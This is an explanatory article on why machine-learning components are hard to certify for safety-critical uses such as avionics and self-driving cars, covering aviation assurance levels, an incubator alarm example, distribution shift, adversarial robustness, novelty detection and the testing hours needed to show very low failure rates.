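# Machine learning in safety-critical applications: why it is hard to assure and in what order developers introduce it

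## What a safety-critical application is and how conventional software is approved for one

A safety-critical application is one in which failure can cause death, serious injury, or severe damage to property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, car brakes, ventilators, radiotherapy machines and reactor shutdown systems. Some safety-critical applications now use machine learning, in which a computer derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) lists medical imaging, traffic control, self-driving vehicles and avionics among them. Such systems are hard to approve partly because the way regulators approve ordinary software assumes that somebody wrote the rules down.

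### Risk, assurance and certification

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a fire in an aircraft's cargo hold. Risk combines how often the harm would occur with how severe it would be, so a rare reactor meltdown can be compared with a common car crash. No system has zero risk, so engineers count a system as safe when its risk falls below the level that society tolerates. That level depends on how the system is used and changes over time. The National Academies committee points out that an airliner and the same aircraft in military service have different tolerable risks, and that the Wright brothers accepted dangers nobody would accept today.

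Assurance is the work and the evidence that justify confidence that a system's risks are acceptable. Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product meets the rules for its use. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes all certification as scrutiny of an argument that the evidence about a system justifies the claims about its safety. In some industries, the developer has to write out that argument as a safety case, also called an assurance case. For aviation software, the developer mostly follows a standard that lists the evidence to produce. The committee that drafted the standard worked out why that evidence suffices, but usually did not record its argument.

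Rushby sees a trade-off between standards and safety cases. A standard incorporates past experience and sets a reliable minimum, but it changes slowly and can fit a new kind of design badly. A safety case can fit a new design closely, but it can also be bad. An independent review of the 2006 crash of a Nimrod military aircraft found that the aircraft's safety case was worthless.

A system is found safe only for its operating domain, the stated conditions in which it has to work. For a large aeroplane, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance, defines these conditions as the operating envelope in the flight manual, any changes to that envelope in emergency procedures, and the outside conditions the aircraft can reasonably be expected to meet, such as turbulence, lightning and rain.

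### How aviation grades criticality

The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes by the severity of their effects, and the more severe the class, the less probable the failure must be. The last column of the table below gives the design assurance level (DAL) for each class, which sets how rigorous the development must be.

| Class | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | DAL |
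|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of margin, slight extra work for the crew | about 10⁻³ or less (for reference; no proof needed) | D |
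| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no limit | E |

Engineers calculate these average probabilities by dividing the number of times they expect the condition to occur over the lives of all aircraft of the type by the total hours those aircraft will fly.

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British authority estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that the design of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, which gave an allowance of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such accidents together. The authority then assumed, without counting, that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and split the allowance equally, which gives 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. The FAA has kept the figure, with heavy caveats, because the service record of aircraft built to it has stayed acceptable.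 It applies the figure only to "statistically controllable" contributors and does not accept it as grounds for dismissing a failure that experience shows can happen. A separate rule forbids any design in which a single failure leads to catastrophe.

For software, the DAL determines which objectives the developer has to meet from DO-178C, an industry document that US and European regulators accept. The European regulator's guidance, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), calls for the developer to satisfy every objective for the assigned level. The previous edition, DO-178B, had 66 objectives at Level A, 65 at B, 57 at C and 28 at D. At each level, people independent of the development team had to carry out the work for some of them.

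Other industries have their own grades. General industrial systems use Safety Integrity Levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, where 4 is the most critical. Carmakers use Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL) from A to D, where D is the most critical, the reverse of aviation's order.

### The V-model, followed through an incubator alarm

The usual diagram of rigorous development is a V. The left arm runs down from hazard analysis through requirements and design to code. The right arm runs back up through tests of increasing scope, each checking the product against the matching step on the left. The aim is to find mistakes early, when they cost least to fix.

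The *Requirements Engineering Management Handbook* (Lempia and Miller, 2009), written for the FAA, works through the example of a thermostat in an incubator for newborns. It applies aviation's methods to the thermostat, although it is not an aircraft part, and the example is small enough to follow in full detail.

**Hazard analysis.** The hazard is prolonged exposure of the infant to unsafe heat or cold. Lempia and Miller class it as catastrophic and allow it a probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. They then draw a fault tree, a diagram that works back from the hazard to the failures that could cause it. They find four, which are failures of the temperature sensor, the nurse's control panel, the thermostat and the heater. Any one of these could cause the hazard, so the four must share the allowed probability, and each gets 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Parts that reliable would cost far too much. It is cheaper to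 add an independent monitor that sounds an alarm when the air gets too hot or too cold. A failed thermostat then causes harm only if the alarm and the nurse's ordinary observation also fail, and the thermostat, heater and monitor each need only 10⁻⁵. The sensor and the panel must still meet the stricter limit, because the thermostat and the monitor would both act on a false reading.

**Requirements.** The monitor must sound the alarm within 5 seconds. The infant has to be out of the incubator within 15 seconds of the temperature leaving the safe range, and a nurse on normal watch needs 10 of them. Lempia and Miller break this down into rules that leave nothing to interpretation. If the nurse has set the alarm limits at 95 and 101 °F, the rules come to this:

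- While the monitor is starting up, the alarm is off.
- In normal running, below 95 or above 101, the alarm is on.
- In normal running, within the half degree just inside either limit, the alarm stays as it was, which stops it from flickering on and off.
- In normal running, from 95.5 to 100.5, the alarm is off.
- If the monitor has failed, the alarm is on.

Every combination of mode and temperature falls under exactly one rule. A tester therefore knows the right output for any input before running anything.

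**Design, code and traceability.** The designers keep the monitor independent of the thermostat so that one fault cannot disable both. In code, the second rule becomes a single decision that switches the alarm on if the monitor is in normal mode and the temperature is either below the lower limit or above the upper one. For traceability, the developer records the links from the hazard down to that line of code and back up again. The developer can then find any requirement that was left out of the code, and any code that no requirement calls for, which somebody has to remove or justify.

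**Tests and structural coverage.** Testers write their tests from the requirements. They then measure structural coverage, meaning how much of the code those tests exercised. Level A demands a fairly strict form, modified condition/decision coverage. The tests must drive each decision both ways, and must also show that each condition inside it can change the outcome by itself. For the alarm decision, four tests do it:

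| Monitor mode | Temperature | Does the decision switch the alarm on? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94 °F | Yes |
| Normal | 98 °F | No |
| Normal | 102 °F | Yes |
| Starting up | 94 °F | No |

The first two tests differ only in whether the air is too cold, the second and third only in whether it is too hot, and the first and last only in the mode. The two tests in each pair have different results.

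Rushby explains that deriving tests from the requirements but measuring their coverage on the code does more than make testing thorough. It also forces the requirements to be as detailed as the code, because tests written from vague requirements would never reach every branch. A branch that no test reaches may be dead code, which experience shows can run in circumstances that the requirements did not foresee.

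**Independent review.** One requirement in the handbook shows why this step is needed. It sets the monitor's alarm range to the *desired* temperature range, the narrower range that the thermostat aims for. This looks like a mistake. A programmer could implement the requirement faithfully, with complete traces, and the code would pass every test written from it. The nurse would then get an alarm whenever the incubator drifted slightly off target. To catch the mistake, a reviewer has to compare the requirement with its purpose.

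Real flight-software failures show much the same pattern. According to Rushby, incident reports trace essentially all of them to wrong requirements and none to programming errors. Rushby also wrote that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software at that time. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes came later, in 2018 and 2019, and fit the pattern because the flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor, as its design allowed.

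### Why software gets a level and not a failure rate

The 10⁻⁵ in the incubator example applies to a whole function, including its hardware, and nobody assigns it to the software. Hardware parts break at random, at rates that engineers can measure and combine. A design error is present from the start, and the software fails in the same way whenever it receives the inputs that trigger the error. *Introduction to DO-178C*, by the aerospace software firm Rapita Systems, states that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors.

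Exhaustive testing can find such errors in a simple device. A complex device has too many states to test or even list, as the FAA guidance acknowledges, and no feasible amount of random testing would demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. Aviation regulators therefore ask for more rigorous development as the possible harm grows, and do not assign a failure rate to the resulting software.

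This leaves what Rushby calls a conundrum. The safety targets are rates of failure, while the evidence at every DAL is about correctness. Why should more evidence of correctness mean fewer failures per hour? Rushby's answer, which builds on earlier work by Littlewood and others, goes through the probability that the software is perfect, in the sense that it will never suffer a safety failure however long it runs. In simplified form, for a system that acts on demand:

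P(failure on a demand) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(failure on a demand, if it is imperfect)

Regulators of nuclear protection systems assume that the software is imperfect, which sets the first factor to 1, and require random testing until the second factor is below about 10⁻³. Aviation regulators instead assume that imperfect software will fail, which sets the second factor to 1, so their assessment depends entirely on the first.

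For Level A to deliver one failure in a billion hours by this route, the chance that the software is imperfect would also have to be about one in a billion. Rushby does not believe it is that low. From the incidents on record, he guesses that recent aircraft software fails at perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse, and that Level A reduces the chance of imperfection only to about one in ten thousand. If this rough guess is anywhere near right, a good part of aviation's safety comes from things outside the standard that a new technology mostly lacks at the start: extensive whole-system testing, firms with long experience, honest accident investigation, and designs that change slowly.

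### How a model is trained

Unlike conventional software, a learned component, such as a neural network, gets its behaviour from data. Goodloe writes in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a NASA paper, that "the data is the algorithm". In supervised learning, probably the most common approach proposed for safety-critical systems, developers collect examples, such as street images, and label each with the right answer, such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". The network is a long formula arranged in layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. Training begins with meaningless weights. The network produces an answer for an example, and an algorithm measures how far the answer is from the label, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would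 have reduced the error. This repeats over the whole collection, usually many times. Nobody writes a rule for what a pedestrian looks like, and any rule the network learns is spread across its weights, often millions of them.

To estimate the network's error rate, developers hold some labelled examples back from training and count its mistakes on them. If it gets 100 wrong out of 10,000, the estimated error rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8% to 1.2%. This estimate applies to images drawn in the same way as the test images, and it may not hold in another city or in snow. It also does not predict which of the next thousand images the network will get wrong. Goodloe concludes that such a test supports a statistical argument at best, since nothing precisely defines how the network should respond to new inputs. In the incubator software, one wrong output reveals a fault that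 a programmer can trace to a line of code and fix. Traceability and structural coverage are of little help with the network's errors, because none of them can be traced to a line that somebody wrote.

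## Why learned components defeat the usual assurance methods

Conventional assurance depends on tracing each hazard to a requirement, then to a line of code, then to a test. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), a report by an aerospace research group whose members included Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA, notes that the aviation standards require explicitly specified behaviour and links from the specification to the source code. A learned component never has these links, and it usually has no such specification either.

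### Requirements and traceability

The incubator alarm had exactly one rule for every temperature. For a car's camera system, engineers cannot break down the requirement "detect a pedestrian" into rules about pixels. A person in a wheelchair counts as a pedestrian, and so does a child half behind a parked car, but a life-size figure on a poster does not. No list of such cases, however long, would give a programmer something to implement. Goodloe uses the term "actionable specification" for a requirement that engineers can refine into a precise relation between input and output. A bird classifier has no such specification, because its developers may have gigabytes of labelled pictures but no definition of a hummingbird in them.

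The labelled examples therefore serve as the specification. The National Academies committee points out that this specification will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect every combination of camera image and laser scan. Even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so about 10⁷³⁹⁸ different pictures are possible. Safety therefore depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input partway between two examples should get a response partway between their labels. Some learning algorithms have trouble meeting that assumption.

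The examples also contain mistakes. People label street images by drawing a box around each object and naming what is in it, and a missing or badly placed box can make the network perform worse. In the incubator project, a reviewer could catch the wrong alarm range by comparing one sentence with its purpose, but a reviewer of these labels would have to check every box in every image. Testers also have no rule that gives the right answer for a new input, so a person has to label each test image by hand.

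Traceability fails for a related reason. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) explains that a conventional designer derives each lower-level requirement from the one above it and can justify the step. When a system learns its behaviour, "those links are broken". The lowest level may be a network with thousands of weights, each used in simple arithmetic and none corresponding to a requirement.

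Developers can still trace the ordinary code that runs the network, but only as far as the network's definition. This tracing shows that the computer does the network's arithmetic correctly, but not that the result is what the aircraft needs. A network can also lack a required behaviour or have one that nobody asked for, and reading its weights won't reveal either fault.

### Coverage and failure analysis

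Structural coverage is informative for conventional software because different inputs take different paths through the code. In a neural network, every input passes through every unit, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage, as engineers at two helicopter makers and an avionics firm note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer).

Modified condition/decision coverage, the stricter measure that Level A requires, does no better. According to *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018), full coverage is trivial if each unit applies a smooth curve (tanh) to its sum, because the code then contains no decisions. If each unit instead outputs its sum when positive and zero otherwise (ReLU), every unit is a decision. A network of 1,000 such units has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, so full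 coverage is intractable.

Researchers have invented substitutes that measure activity inside the network instead of lines of code. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) tested whether test sets with higher coverage contain more of the inputs that make a network fail. For one measure modelled on Level A's, the experimenters built 200 test sets of 1,000 pictures each, with varying shares of pictures altered to fool the network. The correlation between coverage and the share of altered pictures was −0.54, so the sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer failures. The exact figure means little because this was a small experiment on one network with one kind of attack, but five other measures of this kind also failed to show even a moderate positive correlation. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled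 Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, still judge that neural coverage gives limited evidence about a whole system's safety.

Developers also lose the pressure towards detailed requirements that Rushby described, because one vague test of a network can satisfy the coverage measure.

The remaining step is failure analysis. In a failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part can fail and work out the consequences. An incubator's heater can stick on or off, and engineers can list both failures before it is built. But the FAA warns that a learned component's anomalous behaviour may not be identified, "or even identifiable". For example, a pedestrian detector might miss people in yellow raincoats at dusk, a failure engineers would be unlikely to think of listing.

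Engineers can still list the *effects* of failures, such as "misses a pedestrian" or "reports one who is not there", and design the rest of the system around them. But they don't know under what circumstances each will happen, or how often. The FAA suggests extensive stress testing of the component, then further tests of the system and the aircraft, but these can miss failures that nobody thought to provoke.

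### Rare cases and misleading cues

The National Academies committee found that learned components have significant error rates for two reasons. First, sensors capture only part of the scene. A camera cannot capture what is behind a lorry, for example. Second, machine learning is statistical, and its errors are not evenly distributed.

Training usually reduces the average error over all the examples. In an invented example, 98% of the scans in a hospital's collection are of common types and 2% are of a rare type, and the trained network gets 1% of the common scans and 20% of the rare ones wrong. The overall error rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 1.4%, which looks respectable. Even a perfect score on the rare type would lower that rate by only 0.4 points, so training puts little weight on improving it. In a safety-critical application, the rare cases may be the ones in which people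 die. The committee concluded that today's learned components do not yet meet the standards for safety-critical use. Their statistical basis gives too little weight to rare events, and nobody can guarantee that they will perform equally well everywhere in the operating domain.

Training can also teach a system to rely on the wrong evidence. Developers of a system for telling bears from dogs found that it was using snow in the background as a critical sign of a bear. If most of the bears in the collection stand in snow, this cue lowers the error in training. It also improves the score on an ordinary accuracy test, because the held-back test images come from the same collection. The system would still misclassify a husky in snow or a bear in summer.

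Testers can look for such cues by changing the backgrounds of images and checking whether the answer changes, or by using tools that highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to an answer. The National Academies committee describes these tools as labour-intensive, like debuggers. Developers can break up a false association in the training data once they suspect it. To guarantee that every learned association has a causal basis, they would need to do more, such as carry out controlled interventions during data collection, which a safety-critical setting may not allow.

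### When conditions change

Standard learning theory assumes that the training data, the test data and the inputs received in operation come from one unchanging distribution. Distribution shift occurs when that assumption fails, and the National Academies committee traces it to three causes.

- **Gaps in the data.** The operating domain contains conditions that the training examples cover poorly. A network that learned stop signs from clear photographs would have difficulty with the same signs in harsher conditions. A robot that had learned to grasp objects succeeded far less often once the scene or the shape of its gripper changed.
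- **Simulation.** Developers often simulate events that are too rare or dangerous to record, such as a child running in front of a car. Simulated images differ from real ones, and what the network learned from them may not carry over.
- **A different mix of cases.** A medical imaging system may learn from patients at a university hospital and then go into use at one that serves veterans or a rural population. In the invented example above, if the rare type made up 30% of scans at the new hospital, the overall error rate would rise from 1.4% to 6.7%. The network itself would not have changed at all.

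The usual defence is to keep the system inside its operating domain. For example, a driver-assistance system may be allowed to run only on motorways, by day and in good weather. Satellite positioning can confirm that the car is on a motorway, but the system has to detect darkness, fog and rain from camera images, often with another learned component. That component also makes errors, so the car may sometimes keep driving in fog that the system was never meant to handle.

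### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network gets it wrong. This is one of the few faults of learned components that engineers can define exactly. In the form that Goodloe gives, a network N is robust at an input x₀ if every input x within a distance δ of x₀ gets the same label:

‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ ⇒ N(x) = N(x₀)

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image classifiers against this definition with a standard set of attacks. Its best-known track uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes and cats, and lets the attacker shift each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. In April 2026 the figures for ordinary and defended networks were these:

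| Network | Correct on normal pictures | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 10 classes | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Best defended network, 10 classes | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Best defended network, 100 classes | 75.22% | 42.66% |

The figures for 100 classes come from RobustBench's separate track for CIFAR-100, a harder collection of the same kind. On ten classes, defences have improved much since 2018, when a leading method reached 44%, but the top entry dates from 2024. Every score is an upper limit, because a failed attack does not prove that no other attack would succeed. The score of one defended network on the list fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when researchers found a better attack.

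Defending a network usually makes it less accurate on normal inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended networks with undefended ones. Where the accuracy of an undefended network of the same design was known, the defended networks were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on normal pictures, depending on the task. Goodloe cites strong evidence that a classifier cannot be both robust and accurate. Bunzel's comparison supports a weaker claim, since two defended networks were more accurate than their undefended counterparts, though by less than half a percentage point. A developer who defends a pedestrian detector should expect to check whether it misses more pedestrians in ordinary conditions.

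Stickers on real objects can fool vision systems, but the threat outside the laboratory varies. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some attacks worked every time against certain functions, but the overall success rate was much lower than earlier work suggested. A likely reason is that many commercial systems store a sign's position once they have recognised it, so briefly hiding the sign has little effect.

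The formula above does not describe weather or unfamiliar scenes, which are a bigger worry for accidental harm than an attacker's pixel changes. The attacks still matter to a safety engineer who expects no attackers, because they show that the smoothness assumption can fail so badly that two pictures that look identical to a person get different labels.

### Objects that the model cannot represent as new

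Many safety-critical applications run in what the National Academies committee calls an open world, where new kinds of vehicle, object or disease will appear even inside the operating domain. The committee found that such systems need an "outer loop" for detecting new things, collecting data on them, and retraining and extending the system to handle them. Learned components are especially weak at detection, which all the later steps depend on.

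A network converts each image into an internal list of numbers, its features, and uses them to pick a label. Training preserves only the features that help with the task, so a new object that differs from the known ones in some other respect can have entirely familiar features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network did not need to learn what separates cats from dogs to tell cats from vehicles, and the features of the two animals overlapped heavily. A standard detector that flags unusual features scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

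The other common approach flags inputs on which the network is unsure of the label. Li and colleagues argue that being unsure of the label is different from the input being unfamiliar. A network trained on cats can be unsure about a blurred cat, while a network trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of them. To find out how much a better detector could achieve, they took four networks trained on ImageNet, a large and varied image collection, and gave a simple classifier labelled features from both the known and the new images, an advantage no real detector has. The classifier still could not cleanly separate the hardest new images from the known ones, which means the features lacked the necessary information. Bigger networks, more data and groups of networks did not remove the problem.

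Specialised training can make even absurd inputs hard to spot. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, report on networks trained only on medical images. With the detector set to accept 95% of genuine medical images, it also accepted 53% of pictures of handwritten digits. Their explanation treats training as minimising

L = I(x; z) − β · I(z; y)

Here x is the image, z its internal features and y the label. I(a; b) is the information that a carries about b, and β sets the weight given to predicting the label relative to keeping the features compact. Whatever marks an image as an X-ray is the same throughout the training set, so it does not help to tell one disease from another. Keeping it would raise the first term without improving the second. Yang and colleagues prove that, under ideal compression, the best solution discards it completely. Real networks keep some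 of it, though often too little for reliable detection.

They also tested a partial remedy, screening inputs with a second network that had learned from very varied images but had no medical training. A detector built on such a network let through only 0.9% of images from foreign domains, but it let through 79.7% of images of new classes from the same domain. One of the specialised networks let through 61.8% of those same-domain images. Combining the two kinds of network would therefore catch the handwritten digit but could easily still miss a disease that was absent from the training data.

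*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that perfect detection is impossible in general when known and new inputs overlap. Developers also cannot measure in advance how good their detector is. Once they collect examples of something new, they normally train on them, so the examples are no longer new. If they hold some back for testing, the result is valid only if future surprises resemble those examples. The National Academies committee found that nobody can check this assumption before deployment, and the same holds for detectors meant to notice when a system has left its operating domain.

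### From the training computer to the aircraft

A network that passes its tests may differ slightly from the one that runs onboard. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers train on powerful computers, with tools and languages that may not suit safety-critical equipment, and then convert the network to run on a small onboard computer. Conversion often involves rounding the weights. If a detector reports a pedestrian when its score exceeds 0.500, an image that scores 0.502 on the training computer might score 0.498 after rounding, and the detector would miss the pedestrian. Most images score far from the threshold, so rounding doesn't change their results, and a quick comparison can miss the difference.

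This is among the easier difficulties to address, since developers can run the same inputs through both versions and compare the outputs. ED-324/ARP6983, the aviation standard that industry and regulators have been working on, calls for evidence that the trained model's performance is preserved after the move. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers have to check this in the integrated system, because checking the hardware and software items separately cannot establish it.

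### What a frozen model and a small network still allow

Most neural networks proposed for aviation are frozen, meaning they do not change in use. A frozen model gives the same output whenever it runs on the same input and the same equipment, so critics who call these networks unpredictable go too far. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the outputs of trained models "neither random nor unpredictable". Engineers can replay a failure, study it, and confirm that a new version fixes it. They can't do this reliably with a model that keeps learning in service, because nobody can assess every version of it. In 2020 AVSI concluded that the first uses in commercial aviation would be limited to models that do not learn in service, and the FAA has since taken the same position.

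Repeatability has limits, though. Bezzecchi and colleagues also write that a model will respond consistently to similar inputs, but the adversarial results contradict this for image networks unless "similar" has a special meaning. Freezing a model also conflicts with the outer loop that open worlds require. Each retrained version needs fresh assurance, which limits how often the developer can respond to something new.

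The case for learned components is strongest where a small network replaces a calculation that engineers already know how to do. Goodloe gives aircraft collision avoidance and fuel management as examples. In fuel management, a network might need far less computing than the conventional program. Testers can check the network against the conventional method, which gives the right answer for any input, whereas perception has no such method to check against. They can also try combinations of values across the whole input range, which is impossible for images. If the calculation takes five numbers and they try 100 values of each, a computer checking a million cases per second would finish all 10¹⁰ in under three hours.

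The small network's weights are no more traceable than any other network's, and structural coverage is still meaningless. Testers must also account for inputs that fall between the values they tried. Formal verification, which proves properties mathematically, can help with this while networks are small. If the original calculation was wrong for its purpose, the network will reproduce the mistake. The table shows how these difficulties vary with the kind of model.

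| | Small network replacing a known calculation | Network that interprets images | Large language or vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written requirement | The old calculation | Examples stand in for it | Examples stand in for it, and the task is often open-ended |
| Right answer for a test input | A program computes it | A person labels it | People may disagree about it |
| Tracing weights to requirements | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
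| Testing across the input range | Feasible if inputs are few | Infeasible | Infeasible, and inputs may include any text |
| Spotting unfamiliar inputs | Mostly a check of ranges | Unreliable | Possibly better, with no guarantee |
| Same output for the same input | Yes, if frozen | Yes, if frozen | Only if the developer also turns off random sampling |

### What grows with large language models

A foundation model, such as a large language model, is a very large model that learns from broad data and then serves many tasks. Foundation models that take in both images and text, called vision-language models, have begun to appear in research on self-driving cars. Zheng and colleagues argue that foundation models conflict with nearly everything software engineers rely on: explicit specifications, predictable interfaces, traceable execution, and independently checkable results. The firm that builds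 one into a vehicle often did not train it, so it may be unable to inspect the training examples that serve as the specification. The National Academies committee judged it infeasible to scale existing verification methods far enough to give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models.

Longer chains of learned components add another difficulty. A car might turn a camera image into a description of the scene, the description into a plan, and the plan into steering. Zheng and colleagues warn that information about uncertainty can get lost at each step. A camera network that assigns only a 60% probability to a cyclist may output "cyclist ahead" without the probability, or leave the cyclist out. In either case, the planner lacks the information it needs to slow down and wait for a better view. A high benchmark score for the model therefore does not establish that the car will behave safely.

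However, broad training may ease the problem of novelty. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes vision-language models as promising in unexpected driving situations, but considers printed patches that fool them a major concern. The medical-image experiments also support this, because the network with the most varied training was by far the best at rejecting images from unfamiliar domains. But the same network was poor at noticing new classes within a familiar domain, and more varied data cannot guarantee that the training examples cover every way in which a future object will differ.

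## How much testing a very low failure rate would need

If nobody can check a learned component against a written requirement, developers can instead run it for a long time and count its failures. This works well for modest failure rates, but testing for the rates that aviation requires would take hundreds of thousands of years.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is

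P(no failure in n hours) = e^(−λn)

Suppose testers run the system for n hours and see no failure. The chance of this is e^(−λn), which falls as the true failure rate λ rises. It equals 5% when λ = ln 20 ÷ n, or about 3/n. Any higher rate would produce no failures less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. At this confidence level, the strongest claim that a thousand failure-free hours can support is that the rate is below about 0.003 per hour. To support a claim that the rate is below r, testers need about 3/r failure-free hours.

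For the rates in aviation's severity classes, the rule gives these test times:

| Class | Rate per hour | Failure-free hours | One unit, day and night | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 125 days | 3 hours |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

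The allowed rate falls by a factor of a hundred from each class to the next, so the hours rise by the same factor. Even these figures are optimistic, because the rule rests on four assumptions:

- **Constant rate, independent failures.** An hour in fog tells testers little that the previous hour in the same fog did not, so it should not count as a full extra hour.
- **Representative conditions.** The test has to contain the same mix of weather, traffic or patients as real use.
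- **An unchanged system.** All n hours have to come from the same version.
- **No missed failures.** Somebody has to recognise each wrong output, which for an image network means that people check the images.

### Two arguments from 1993

Two papers published in 1993 argued that better testing could not close this gap. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The average wait for the first failure would be 1.14 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

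They then examined the usual ways of getting more out of a test. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In data from an earlier experiment, a program's probability of failing on an input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six versions. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

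Developers can also use redundancy to try to reduce the testing needed. If three separately written programs take a majority vote, and each fails independently once in a million runs, two of them fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as long as testing the whole system. Two networks that learned from similar street images may also fail together, since a half-hidden pedestrian is hard for both to detect.

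Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives only one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, 1.3 years of testing would be enough. This could help with some protection systems that rarely have to act, but not with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs every second.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, started from what an observer is entitled to believe. For someone with no prior opinion who has watched a system run for t hours without failure, the chance that it survives another s hours is

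t ÷ (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is only one half. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, a system must first be observed running for a billion hours without failure. A good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance. If a development method has succeeded on all of n projects, then by similar reasoning its chance of succeeding on the next is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), so after ten successes there is still one chance in twelve of failure.

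The one-in-a-billion requirement seemed reasonable to Littlewood and Strigini, because it leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. But the fleet would fly only roughly 100 million hours in that time, a thirtieth of the hours needed under the 3/n rule, so all the aircraft would be retired before they had shown that they met the requirement.

### The road version

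Fatal car crashes are common enough to make the amount of testing needed look more manageable. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

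The benchmark has changed since then. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, put the rate for 2024 at 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles. It fell to 1.10 in 2025 and 1.02 in the first half of 2026, according to Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. At these rates, the test would need 252, 272 and 294 million miles, so it gets longer as human drivers get safer. The full-year 2025 rate is a better benchmark than the half-year 2026 rate, because the rate for the first half of 2025, 1.05, was also lower than the rate for that full year.

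Kalra and Paddock called such distances impossible to drive before release. Fleets in service can now reach them, and Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. But RAND asked what a developer could show before release, and a company accumulates these miles afterwards, over successive software versions.

Testing for less severe outcomes takes far less driving. At the rates RAND used, a fleet would need 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash. Lowering the confidence level reduces the mileage much less. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level the rule becomes 0.7/n, so the death-rate test for 2025 would still take 63 million miles, and it would pass half of all fleets whose true rate was exactly at the limit.

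### What a failure or an update does to the sum

If one failure occurs during the test, testers have to ask how likely it was to see *at most* one:

e^(−λn) × (1 + λn) = 0.05

With one death, the solution is λ = 4.74/n. The required distance for the 2025 death rate rises from 272 to 431 million miles, and a second death would raise it to 572 million. Testers also cannot keep driving until the figures look good, because each additional check gives an unsafe system another chance to pass by luck.

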